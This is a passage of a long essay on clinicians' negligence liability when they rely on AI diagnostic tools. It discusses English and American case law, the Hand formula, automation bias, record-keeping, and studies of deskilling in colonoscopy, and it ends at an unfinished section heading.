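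Doctors have to take account of a tool's limits that they know or should know about, such as those in the instructions or in professional guidance. English courts also consider any unusual knowledge the doctor has, so a radiologist who has read an audit showing that the tool often misses thin bleeds has to act on it, even if colleagues have never seen the audit. Berz adds that if a tool is known to do worse in one group of patients, the doctor may have to tell a patient in that group. Often, though, nobody has told the doctor which groups those are. Mello and Guha note that because tools work better for some groups than others, it is hard to prove that a physician should have distrusted the output for a particular patient.

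The man's age and blood thinner were also warning signs, and Berz expects clinicians to weigh the tool's output against such evidence. She thinks they can reasonably rely even on an output they can't explain if an examination, scan or laboratory test independently confirms it. A glance at the scan after reading "no bleed" would hardly count as independent confirmation.

### Four kinds of error

Much then depends on how hard the error was to see.

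| Kind of error | Example | Was missing it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by the chart | A chatbot recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | Almost certainly |
| Visible on a normal independent look | Software reports no bleed on a scan where a competent radiologist would see one | Probably |
| Visible only with extra tests | A faint line may be blood or a flaw in the image, and only a repeat scan would settle it | Depends on the danger to the patient and the cost of the test |
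| Invisible to any clinician | A tool tailors a treatment to the patient using patterns that no doctor can check | Probably not, if using the tool was reasonable |

Doctors have little defence when the chart contradicts the AI's advice, provided a competent doctor would have read the relevant part of the chart. A competent doctor would see an allergy on the front page, but might not find a remark in a ten-year-old letter among 400 documents. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, expect courts to require doctors to rely heavily on AI in future, but even they make an exception for a clearly ludicrous diagnosis. A doctor who acted on one would be negligent, and perhaps grossly negligent.

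If a normal look would have revealed the error, the court will want expert evidence on what a competent colleague would have seen. The man's senior colleague saw the blood straight away, which helps his case. But some bleeds are harder to see than others, and even the Stockholm specialists missed some.

A clinician's good record won't excuse missing an error of this kind. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) draws on legal scholar Mark Grady's observation that negligence law demands "perfect compliance". A driver who looks away once after 20 years of paying attention is still liable for the resulting crash. Selbst worries that supervising AI will make such lapses common.

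Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that reduces its doctors' job to reviewing a tool's output, then gives them so many patients that they have little time to do it. They question whether it is fair to hold doctors fully liable when they had no real control. A court could consider how much time a doctor had when judging negligence. A radiologist who signs a report has still vouched for the reading, though the stronger complaint may be against the clinic.

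Errors that only an extra test would reveal are harder to classify. Berz argues that a doctor may have a duty to investigate further when the consequences are grave and the doctor can't see any rationale for the output. This duty can't require a repeat scan for every patient, so a court has to weigh the cost of the test against the danger.

Selbst argues that a doctor has no principled basis for contradicting the tool when its error is one that no clinician could see. If a treatment tailored to one patient fails, it may be impossible to tell even afterwards whether another treatment would have worked better.

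But clinicians can sometimes catch an error even when they can't detect the flaw in the software that caused it. The nurse in Mello's example could not check the sepsis score, but she could examine the patient. A court would therefore need to know whether she could have noticed his decline. If she could have, her inability to check the calculation would be a weak defence.

Errors can also be easier to see when a model is interpretable. Selbst describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, probably because asthma patients sought help early and received emergency treatment, but treating asthma as protective would be dangerous. The researchers noticed the pattern only because they had built the model to be interpretable. Selbst thinks a doctor who could see it and still failed to overrule the model might be negligent. If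 the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would not have known whether to believe it.

Experience with a tool can have a similar effect. Selbst cites research at Duke's hospitals in which staff using a sepsis tool developed new expertise and intuitions about it. If a hospital learns that its tool fails in a particular type of patient and tells its doctors, a doctor who later misses such an error may be negligent, even if the same mistake was excusable before.

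### Are AI errors foreseeable?

A defendant is generally responsible only for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A doctor can easily foresee that an AI tool will sometimes be wrong and may harm a patient, and Selbst accepts that the type of harm, the risk and the victim are all foreseeable by the usual legal tests. But he argues that the doctor often can't foresee which outputs will be wrong. If using the tool was reasonable and nobody could have detected the error, holding the doctor liable for missing it amounts to strict liability, or liability without fault. Selbst doubts that courts want this, and concludes that injured patients will regularly lose their cases.

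Berz puts more emphasis on the kind of error. English courts don't require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen, so a misdiagnosis can be foreseeable even if nobody understands why the software made it. But a remote possibility is not enough. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman hit by a cricket ball lost her claim because the risk was so small. Berz also accepts that a new tool may fail in ways outside its "knowable risk profile". Patients could counter this with data showing that the tool had repeatedly failed in the same way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that an obscure chain of causes should not make harm unforeseeable, though it concerns developers of autonomous AI agents, not doctors.

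Selbst is right that a doctor can't be blamed for failing to spot an undetectable error, but he gives too little attention to precautions that work without anyone knowing which output is wrong. Suppose an elderly patient who takes blood thinners comes to hospital with a head injury. A doctor who knows that scans and software both miss some bleeds can keep the patient under observation even when the result is "no bleed" and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Whether omitting this precaution is negligent then depends on whether its benefits justify its burdens.

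### What a second look is worth

American lawyers often approach this question with the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

Suppose a second look at a scan costs $15 of a radiologist's time and catches half of the tool's errors, and each missed error costs $500,000 on average. The expected value of the second look is the tool's error rate × ½ × $500,000.

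| Error rate | Value of a $15 second look |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2.50 |

By this test, a second look is worthwhile only if the error rate is at least about 1 in 16,700. Skipping it is therefore plainly negligent at an error rate of 1% but reasonable at 1 in 100,000, even though a missed error would hurt the patient just as badly in either case.

The error rate should be the rate for patients like the claimant. A tool might make one error in 100,000 scans overall but one in 10,000 among older people on blood thinners. A second look would then be justified for that group, though not for most patients. If a third look caught half of the remaining errors, it would be worth only $12.50 per scan in that group, so a radiologist could reasonably stop after the second.

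Berz notes that the formula is not part of English law and is best treated as an aid to thought. English judges weigh the same considerations without doing the calculation. American courts have not simply applied the formula to doctors either. Froomkin and colleagues explain that courts have readily required cost-effective precautions from other industries but were until recently more cautious about medicine, where custom carried more weight.

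Berz also objects that the calculation requires figures that an opaque tool doesn't provide. This is often true, but a court may not need precise figures. In the example, the answer is the same for every error rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Uncertainty matters mainly near the break-even point, or when nobody knows how many of the tool's errors are harmful. Her other objection is harder to answer. A tool can reduce harm on average while increasing it for a small group, such as patients with a rare condition, and a total of costs and benefits will not show the increase.

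Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to errors that people can't perceive. Some tools detect pixel patterns that people can't see, and Htin argues that the burden of checking these tools "effectively approaches infinity". A simpler explanation is that the check catches nothing. A second look may still cost only $15, but if the radiologist has no chance of seeing the error, the look is worth $0 and skipping it is not negligent.

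### Following advice and rejecting it

Doctors can also be liable for rejecting an AI's advice. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers eight situations that differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is correct, and whether the doctor follows it.

| The AI recommends | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
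|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | No injury | Injury, and probable liability |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Injury, but no liability | No injury |
| Non-standard care, which is right for this patient | No injury | Injury, but no liability |
| Non-standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Injury, and probable liability | No injury |

Doctors are liable in only two of the eight situations, and in both they gave non-standard care that injured the patient. The AI's recommendation does not affect liability. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use AI was "as a confirmatory tool". They considered this a drawback, because doctors who fear liability may reject good advice that departs from standard practice.

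The table works best for choices between treatments, where doctors usually know which treatment is standard. It doesn't settle the case of the man with the missed bleed. Standard care for him was a competent reading of the scan, and a radiologist can read competently and still miss a bleed. Placing his case in the table requires first deciding whether the radiologist was careless, which is the point in dispute.

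According to Berz, following a tool that NICE has recommended is reasonable on the face of it, but less so when the tool's instructions warn against doing so or other evidence contradicts its output. For example, a heatmap might highlight a part of the scan that has nothing to do with the suspected disease. Doctors who ignored this and carried out no further checks might be liable.

She would hold a doctor liable for rejecting a tool's correct advice only if the tool was lawful, suitable for the patient, and either endorsed by a body such as NICE or part of ordinary practice. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made its recommendation. Even then, the doctor could depart from the advice, but would have to give a reason. Evidence that the tool was trained on a very different group of patients could be enough, but general unease about AI would not.

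### Must a doctor defer to a better tool?

Froomkin and colleagues expect the law to be less forgiving. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, malpractice law will require doctors to use it, and a doctor who overrides it will take a "terrible malpractice risk". They point out that American courts quickly required X-rays for suspected fractures. They worry that with AI, doctors would lose their skills and nobody would be left to notice the machines' mistakes, so they want the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a human doctor.

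Berz denies that a tool's better statistics alone can create a duty to defer to it. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor using it, and a tool that is better for most patients may be worse for the one being treated. Her article does not cover chatbots or other generative AI, so her conditions would need to be adapted somewhat for advice from an LLM.

Suppose a doctor and an AI tool each check the same 1,000 scans for a bleed. The doctor is wrong on 80 and the tool on 50, including 20 that both get wrong. They disagree on 90 scans, and the tool is right on 60 of those. So a doctor who knows nothing else should defer to the tool when they disagree, which would reduce the errors from 80 to 50.

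But suppose that on 25 of the 90 scans the doctor can point to something the tool did not have, such as the patient's history, and is right on 20 of them. If the doctor overrides the tool only on those 25, the total number of errors falls to 35. It would be 50 if doctors always had to defer to the tool, and 80 if they always followed their own view. The tool's better record is therefore a good reason to require doctors to explain an override, but not to forbid it.

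The two sides are fairly close. Froomkin and colleagues would let doctors depart from the AI's judgment if they could give good reasons, and say that a doctor who believes its diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in. Berz would require a doctor who rejected an endorsed tool to explain why. They disagree mainly about when doctors must give reasons. Froomkin and colleagues would require them once the tool is proven to perform better, while Berz would also require that the tool be endorsed and that the doctor be able to interpret its output.

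Froomkin and colleagues give a good example of why endorsement seems a sensible condition. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths during birth and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these findings, but malpractice verdicts based on the monitoring continued. A body that reviews the evidence and can withdraw its recommendation should make such verdicts less likely.

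The need for an interpretable output is less convincing. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding their mechanisms, because trials have shown that the drugs work. Berz replies that AI tools don't yet have to meet equally clear standards of evidence. That is a reason to demand better trials. If a tool passed them, a doctor could hardly justify rejecting its advice only because it lacked an explanation. In most of the experiments so far, explanations also did little to help clinicians catch errors.

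### Would catching the error have changed the outcome?

However careless the radiologist may have been, the man still has to prove causation. If nothing distinguishes him from other such patients, he should succeed where doctors could have prevented the injury in 60% of them and fail where they could have prevented it in only 40%.

AI also complicates the comparison. Mello asks whether, in fields where clinicians with AI outperform clinicians alone, the patient would have escaped injury without the AI. The answer depends on what the doctor did wrong. If the radiologist should have read the scan more carefully, the court compares what happened with a careful reading. If the complaint is that the radiologist should not have used the software, the court compares what happened with what an unaided radiologist would have done, and that radiologist might have missed the bleed too.

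Taib's mammogram experiment shows how close this second comparison can be. When readers worked alone, they missed about 29% of the cancers that the tool missed, and when they used the tool, they missed 61%. If they would also have missed all of that 29% with the tool, then 32 of every 61 misses with the tool, or 52%, would not have happened without it. That is only just more likely than not, and the experiment was small.

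The same reasoning appears in claims about drugs. In *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd* (2002), which concerned contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injury, the court considered whether proof that a product had doubled the risk would be enough. If a risk exactly doubles, half of the injuries would have happened anyway. The risk of missing a cancer slightly more than doubled in Taib's experiment, but Goddard estimated that wrong advice increased risk by only 26%. Berz adds that this approach requires sound and complete data, and that judges are reluctant to accept statistics in place of direct proof about the individual patient. The man's own scan would be better evidence for his claim than averages from experiments.

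### Records and missing logs

The scan will usually survive, but evidence of what the software showed the radiologist may not. The hospital would need to have kept the software's output and version, and a record of when the radiologist opened the images and signed the report. If the software indicates "no bleed" by displaying nothing, the patient's record may contain no trace that the software was used.

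Berz recommends recording both the AI's advice and how the doctor weighed it. A short note such as "AI negative; thin bright line on left, looks like artefact" would show that the radiologist had searched the scan and made a judgement, whereas an automatic "AI result reviewed" shows almost nothing. In a double read, a time-stamped first opinion would be better evidence that the doctor had thought independently.

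Records can also help the patient's case. Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely, whom Selbst quotes, warn that alert systems create an audit trail of alerts that physicians ignored or turned off. A viewing log might show that the radiologist opened the man's scan for only eight seconds.

If records are missing, an English court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it. Berz discusses two cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not measured noise levels as the law required, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused the claimant's request to draw such an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

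A patient who complains about a missing AI log therefore has to show that someone had a duty to keep it and that it would have been relevant to the alleged mistake. The EU's AI Act will help establish that duty by requiring organisations that use high-risk AI to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI until at least December 2027. Six months is also short for medicine, because a missed cancer can take years to be discovered.

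Patients sometimes rely instead on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a court to infer carelessness from the accident alone. Berz expects this to be difficult with AI, because even well-tested tools make errors and several organisations may share control of a tool.

A missing log matters more for some tools than for others. Experts can look at the man's scan again and judge whether the bleed was visible, even if the software's output has disappeared. A sepsis score is harder to reconstruct, because the patient's data change every few minutes and a later version of the software may calculate the score differently. If the hospital kept no log, nobody may be able to establish what the nurse saw.

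### Hindsight

Anyone who opens the man's scan after his return knows that he had a bleed, which makes a thin line of blood much easier to find. This applies to the senior colleague who saw the blood straight away and to any expert witness who has read the file.

Hindsight distorts every kind of negligence case, but Htin argues that the distortion is worse with AI. Engineers can examine a broken bolt and work out what a careful person could have foreseen. When nobody can explain why a model failed, a court may infer from the patient's harm that the doctor must have been careless.

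Experts could reduce the problem by recreating the conditions the radiologist worked under. They could mix the man's scan with 50 others, mostly normal, and give them to ten radiologists who know nothing about the case. Each would see the software's results and have as much time per scan as the radiologist had that night. If nine of the ten found the blood, the man would have strong evidence of breach. If only two found it, the radiologist would have a much better defence, unless the court decided that the eight who missed it had also fallen below the standard of care.

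## Does it matter that most peers would have missed it too?

An expert witness who opens the man's scan in a quiet office will probably see the blood. But the radiologist's lawyers could point to experiments in which most competent readers made mistakes when the software did. Taib's screening readers typically found only 39% of the cancers that the tool had missed, compared with 71% on their own, and even Dratsch's most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. So most of the radiologist's colleagues may have missed the blood under the same conditions, even if anyone who looked properly could have seen it.

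### Which peer is the measure?

The law compares a doctor with competent members of the same specialty, but this doesn't settle whether those colleagues are assumed to be working alone or with the AI tool, which can decide the case. On Taib's figures, a reader who missed one of those cancers did worse than a typical colleague reading alone, but no worse than one using the tool.

Patients will prefer the comparison with an unaided colleague, because a hospital shouldn't be able to lower the care it owes them by buying software. But this comparison is sometimes too lenient. If the tool outlines a faint bleed and the radiologist dismisses the outline without looking inside it, it is hardly a defence that few radiologists would have found the bleed alone. Unaided colleagues will also become rarer. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, says in Physicians Practice's *Tech at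 warp speed* (2026) that AI can change the standard of care once enough of a specialty uses it. He was discussing whether doctors must use AI at all, but if nearly every radiologist uses it, the competent colleague presumably does too.

Comparing the radiologist with a colleague using the same tool fits the American Law Institute's new text better, since the text refers to similar providers in similar circumstances, and the software's "no bleed" result was one of the circumstances. It is harder to decide what else counts. Fog is a circumstance for drivers, but driving too fast in it isn't careful just because most people do. Similarly, the reassuring result was one of the radiologist's circumstances, but searching less because of it was the radiologist's response. If courts treated that response as a circumstance too, the more a tool lulled doctors into complacency, the lower the standard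 of care they would have to meet.

The best measure is probably a colleague who uses the same tool and takes the precautions the profession recommends, such as reading the scan before looking at the output. This standard accounts for the software's presence but still requires care in using it. It must include only precautions the doctor could have taken. For example, a trainee can't decide first if the list of waiting scans shows the software's result before the images open. Nobody has measured how many bleeds this careful colleague would catch, so experts would have to estimate it.

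### When someone simply misreads a slide

The *Bolam* test suits disagreements about treatment, where two groups of doctors may have good reasons for doing different things. It suits missed findings less well, because no group of doctors thinks overlooking blood is good practice. English judges have faced this problem most directly in cases about laboratory slides, and the leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999).

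Screeners in Kent had reported four cervical smears from three women as negative between 1989 and 1993. All three women developed invasive cancer and had hysterectomies. They won at trial, although, as the BMJ reported, two specialists called by the health authority would not have expected routine screening to pick up such abnormalities at the time. The trial judge thought *Bolam* fitted badly because all the experts agreed that Mrs Penney's screener had been wrong, and disagreed only about whether the mistake was excusable. The Court of Appeal upheld the result but held that *Bolam* still generally applied, since screeners exercise skill and judgement. It divided the case into three questions:

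1. What was there to see on the slide?
2. Could a screener exercising reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

A judge has to answer the first question as a matter of fact, even if experts disagree. The third question decided Mrs Penney's claim. None of the experts argued that the screener could reasonably have failed to see the abnormal cells on her slide. Experts on both sides accepted that screeners should report a slide as negative only if they had "absolute confidence" in it, and should otherwise pass it to a checker. Even a consultant would have found this slide hard to interpret, so a screener could not have been confident. The defence experts' view that a negative report was acceptable contradicted the rule they had accepted, and the judge found that it failed *Bolitho*'s test of logic.

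For the man's scan, the second and third questions separate complacency from bias. If the radiologist noticed a bright line and dismissed it because the software reported no bleed, the third question applies, and *Penney* suggests a strict answer. About one in 72 "no bleed" results was wrong in the British audit, and the risk must be higher when the scan shows a line that might be blood. If the radiologist skimmed the scan and never noticed the line, the second question applies, and *Penney* helps less. Its safeguard works only when a screener feels some doubt, and reassuring software may prevent that doubt.

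The judges did not treat every miss as negligent. National standards expected screeners to miss 5% to 15% of abnormal smears. *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reports that the Department of Health supported the appeal because it feared that the ruling required "unattainable standards of accuracy". The court saw no conflict between its ruling and the national standards, and it was right, because an expected miss rate doesn't identify which misses are excusable. When laboratories reread slides from women who later developed cancer, some show no abnormal cells, some show a few scattered ones that a competent screener would probably miss, and others show cells the screener should have caught. The 61% of cancers that Taib's readers missed with the tool could be a similar mixture.

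*Penney* also shows why a court may give little weight to a colleague who made the same mistake. A laboratory in Birmingham had reread Mrs Cannon's slide in 1996 and again reported it as negative. The judge had no evidence of how the laboratory had done this, and suspected a quick rescreen. Second opinions carried more weight in *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust*, a 2020 High Court case in which the patient said that doctors had mistaken an abdominal infection for dead fatty tissue. Her surgeon had sent the scans to a surgeon at another hospital, who reviewed them with several specialist radiologists and agreed with the original diagnosis. The court found it reasonable to rely on their opinion without a biopsy, according to a note in the Quarterly Medical Law Review. A panel of radiologists who all read the man's scan carefully and saw nothing would therefore be good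 evidence for the defence. Their agreement would carry less weight if they had all skimmed the scan after seeing "no bleed", as the Birmingham laboratory may have skimmed the slide.

In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), Mr Justice Kerr criticised *Penney* but followed it. A pathologist had examined a biopsy from a wound on the claimant's foot and diagnosed a harmless ulcer (Shires, 2017, *Marking the boundaries of Bolam*). It was a melanoma, which had spread to the lymph nodes by the time doctors found it. Kerr called this a "pure diagnosis" case. He reasoned that experts can disagree about a treatment and both be right, but not about whether a misreading was careless, so the judge should choose between them. Under *Penney*, however, he could reject the defence expert's opinion only if it was illogical or otherwise indefensible. He still rejected it, because the expert had applied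 the wrong legal test, according to Braithwaite's *A review of recent clinical negligence cases*. The choice of rule may therefore matter less in practice than his criticism of it suggests.

Both approaches trace back to the Scottish test in *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Penney*. The test is whether the doctor made a mistake that no doctor of ordinary skill would make "if acting with ordinary care". That condition matters because Taib and Dratsch counted what readers did but did not judge whether each reader had taken ordinary care. If most readers missed a cancer because they searched less than they should have, the experiment shows that carelessness is common.

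The Irish Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that this approach need not make every miss negligent. Ruth Morrissey had sued over her cervical smears, and critics feared that the trial judge had made "absolute confidence" a new legal standard. The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed* reports that the judge had cleared one screener of negligence for missing suspicious material on a slide, because competent screeners could have disagreed about it. The Supreme Court added that the standard had come from the expert witnesses, not the court, according to Irish Legal News' *HSE and labs’ appeal dismissed in Ruth Morrissey cervical smear case*. So "absolute confidence" is a rule for cervical screeners, who can pass a slide to a checker. A radiologist working alone at night may have nobody to pass a scan to, and the standard for radiologists would have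 to come from their own evidence about what they expect of each other.

American courts also ask what a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen, and juries usually decide this with the help of expert witnesses. In many states, judges have told juries that a doctor is not liable for a mere error of judgement. New York's highest court restricted this instruction in *Nestorowich v. Ricotta* (2002) to cases where the doctor had chosen between medically acceptable alternatives. A radiologist who never noticed the blood made no such choice, so the instruction would not apply.

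### When common practice is no defence

Even a deliberate practice that most of a profession follows can be negligent. In England this follows from *Bolitho*. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which barges under tow sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

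Washington's Supreme Court extended this reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling's eye doctors diagnosed her glaucoma when she was 32, after it had destroyed much of her vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The ruling is less convincing than *Hooper* because doctors would have to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case, and would alarm many healthy ones. Few courts followed *Helling*, and Washington's legislature passed a law in response the next year.

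The American Law Institute's 2024 text takes a middle course by treating custom only as evidence. It refers to care that similar providers regard as competent, and radiologists could regard a miss as incompetent even if most of them would have made it, just as most drivers would admit that they shouldn't look at their phones. But *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* warns that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

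A shared lapse should be a weaker defence than a shared custom, because at least some doctors have thought about a custom and approved of it. No professional body recommends searching a scan less thoroughly when software finds nothing. Custom is more relevant to how hospitals arrange the work, such as when radiologists see the software's result. Many hospitals deliberately show it before the radiologist opens the images, which has a logical basis, since flagging likely bleeds speeds up treatment. A court would need good evidence that a different arrangement was safer overall before calling this one indefensible.

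### Is automation bias an excuse?

Some lawyers would give doctors no allowance for bias. Olivia Osburn and Robert Botkin, who advise American health companies, write in *How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine* (Physicians Practice, 2026) that an "AI told me so" defence is unlikely to satisfy courts or juries, particularly if the doctor exercised no independent judgement. Their view fits the objective standard, which makes no allowance for inexperience, and it seems right for errors that a glance at the patient's chart would reveal.

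It works less well for errors that are hard to see. The typical reader in Taib's study would be negligent on most of the cancers that the tool missed, despite years of experience in screening. The threat of liability might not make readers more careful either, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors in Mosier and Skitka's experiment. The rule would then mainly move the loss from patients to doctors and their insurers. That may be fair, but it is a reason to compensate patients without proof of fault and doesn't show that the doctors were careless.

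The opposite view is that automation bias is a human limit that lowers what the law can reasonably ask of clinicians. Berz writes that a clinician's obligations depend on what it is reasonable for a human to "grasp and act on in the circumstances". Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors made a related argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, which Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises. They warn that AI may place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Doctors have to follow the tool when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, often without the information to tell which, and they can be blamed for either mistake.

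The experiments support this as a description of what doctors can do. No group of clinicians in them came close to accepting all the right advice and rejecting all the wrong. Negligence law doesn't officially require perfection, and the court in *Penney* accepted that good screeners miss things. But courts consider only the cases that went wrong, one at a time, when everyone knows the correct diagnosis. If judges find each time that the abnormality was visible and the doctor should have seen it, doctors could in effect be required to judge almost perfectly when to rely on the advice.

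However, treating the bias as a fixed limit goes too far. Some of the cancers that Taib's readers missed were hard to see, and trying harder might not have helped. But about half of the misses happened only when readers had the tool, and readers might avoid many of these by working more as they did without it. Making allowances for those misses would also give hospitals and doctors less reason to look for safer ways of working.

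The third view is that automation bias is a known risk, so doctors have to take precautions against it. Drivers can't steer once they have fallen asleep, but the law blames them for driving on when they felt drowsy. Similarly, a radiologist may be unable to ignore an AI's "no bleed" after seeing it, but can decide to read the scan before looking at the AI's output. Clinicians can't easily claim that the risk is obscure, because AHRQ, a US government agency, warns them that people over-rely on automation, particularly when busy or short of time. It adds that clinicians may review AI outputs less carefully to get the time savings the tools were meant to bring.

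On this view, evidence about peers is useful only if the peers took the precautions. A radiologist who read the scan first, recorded an opinion and still missed the bleed has a good defence if most colleagues working this way would have missed it too. But if the radiologist looked at the software's result first because it was quicker, showing that most colleagues who do so make the same mistake only confirms that this was risky.

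This approach also has problems. The evidence for most precautions is thin, and a court can't reasonably fault a doctor for omitting one that may not work. The patient also has to prove that the precaution would probably have prevented the miss. On Taib's figures, that is barely more likely than not even if reading first works perfectly. It won't work perfectly, because some doctors abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. So the third view makes breach easier to prove in some cases but still leaves many patients without compensation.

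A more radical objection is that checking may do more harm than good. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. If that is true of a particular task, the law should stop requiring doctors to check each result and focus on the quality of the tool instead. It doesn't yet seem true of finding bleeds. The on-call doctors in Stockholm, working without the best tool, caught ten of the 17 bleeds it missed, which is an argument for keeping their reading independent of it.

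The third view seems the most convincing because doctors can do what it requires. The second still applies once they have done it, since a doctor who took sensible precautions and missed a faint bleed has reached a real human limit. The first remains right for obvious errors, which a doctor taking sensible precautions would have caught.

### Does skill fade when doctors use AI?

The comparison so far assumes that doctors would read equally well with the tool switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to find polyps. The centres used the software in only some colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the ones done without it and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

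| | Before the centres introduced AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is striking because all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Patients in the second period were somewhat younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

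Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included. The doctors may therefore have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they had changed their habits. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. Part of that difference could be chance, since a centre with unusually good results in one period will tend to do worse in the next. In a later reply to letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

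A larger trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the colonoscopies. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two were unchanged.

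Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But their result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

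Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently than doctors who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

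A missed bleed harms the patient whether the cause is lost skill or changed habits, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and that this is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' work with and without it. Switching off the AI now and then might be enough if the problem is habit, but lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

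### Would the standard fall too?

If courts excused any error that most peers would also have made, the standard of care would fall as the profession's skill declined. Suppose 60 of 100 competent radiologists would find a particular bleed today without AI. If their detection rate fell by a fifth, roughly the relative drop in the Polish study, only 48 would find it. Missing the bleed would then be excused because most radiologists would miss it, even though the scan and the harm to the patient would be the same.

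Expert evidence doesn't fully protect against this. An expert who has read every scan with AI for ten years may sincerely underestimate what a competent radiologist can see alone. *Bolitho* and the American Law Institute's text would allow a court to reject that expert's opinion, but judges can't judge for themselves how visible the blood was on a scan, so they would need evidence from outside current practice.

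Published targets could provide some. Endoscopists have a recommended adenoma detection rate, and about a quarter of them fail to reach it, according to a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The target therefore does more than describe what doctors do, and it won't fall automatically when they get worse. But it applies to hundreds of procedures, so like the expected miss rate in *Penney* it can't settle whether one miss was careless. It can show whether the doctor, or the whole department, had fallen below the recommended rate, if someone measured their work with the AI switched off.

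Osburn and Botkin expect AI to raise the standard of care, because juries and medical boards may come to judge doctors against AI-assisted care. The standard could rise while doctors' unaided skill declines. Doctors might find more bleeds overall but fewer of those the software misses. A court that looked only at the improved total would overlook the patients who depend on a doctor to notice what the software missed.

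## What have courts decided?

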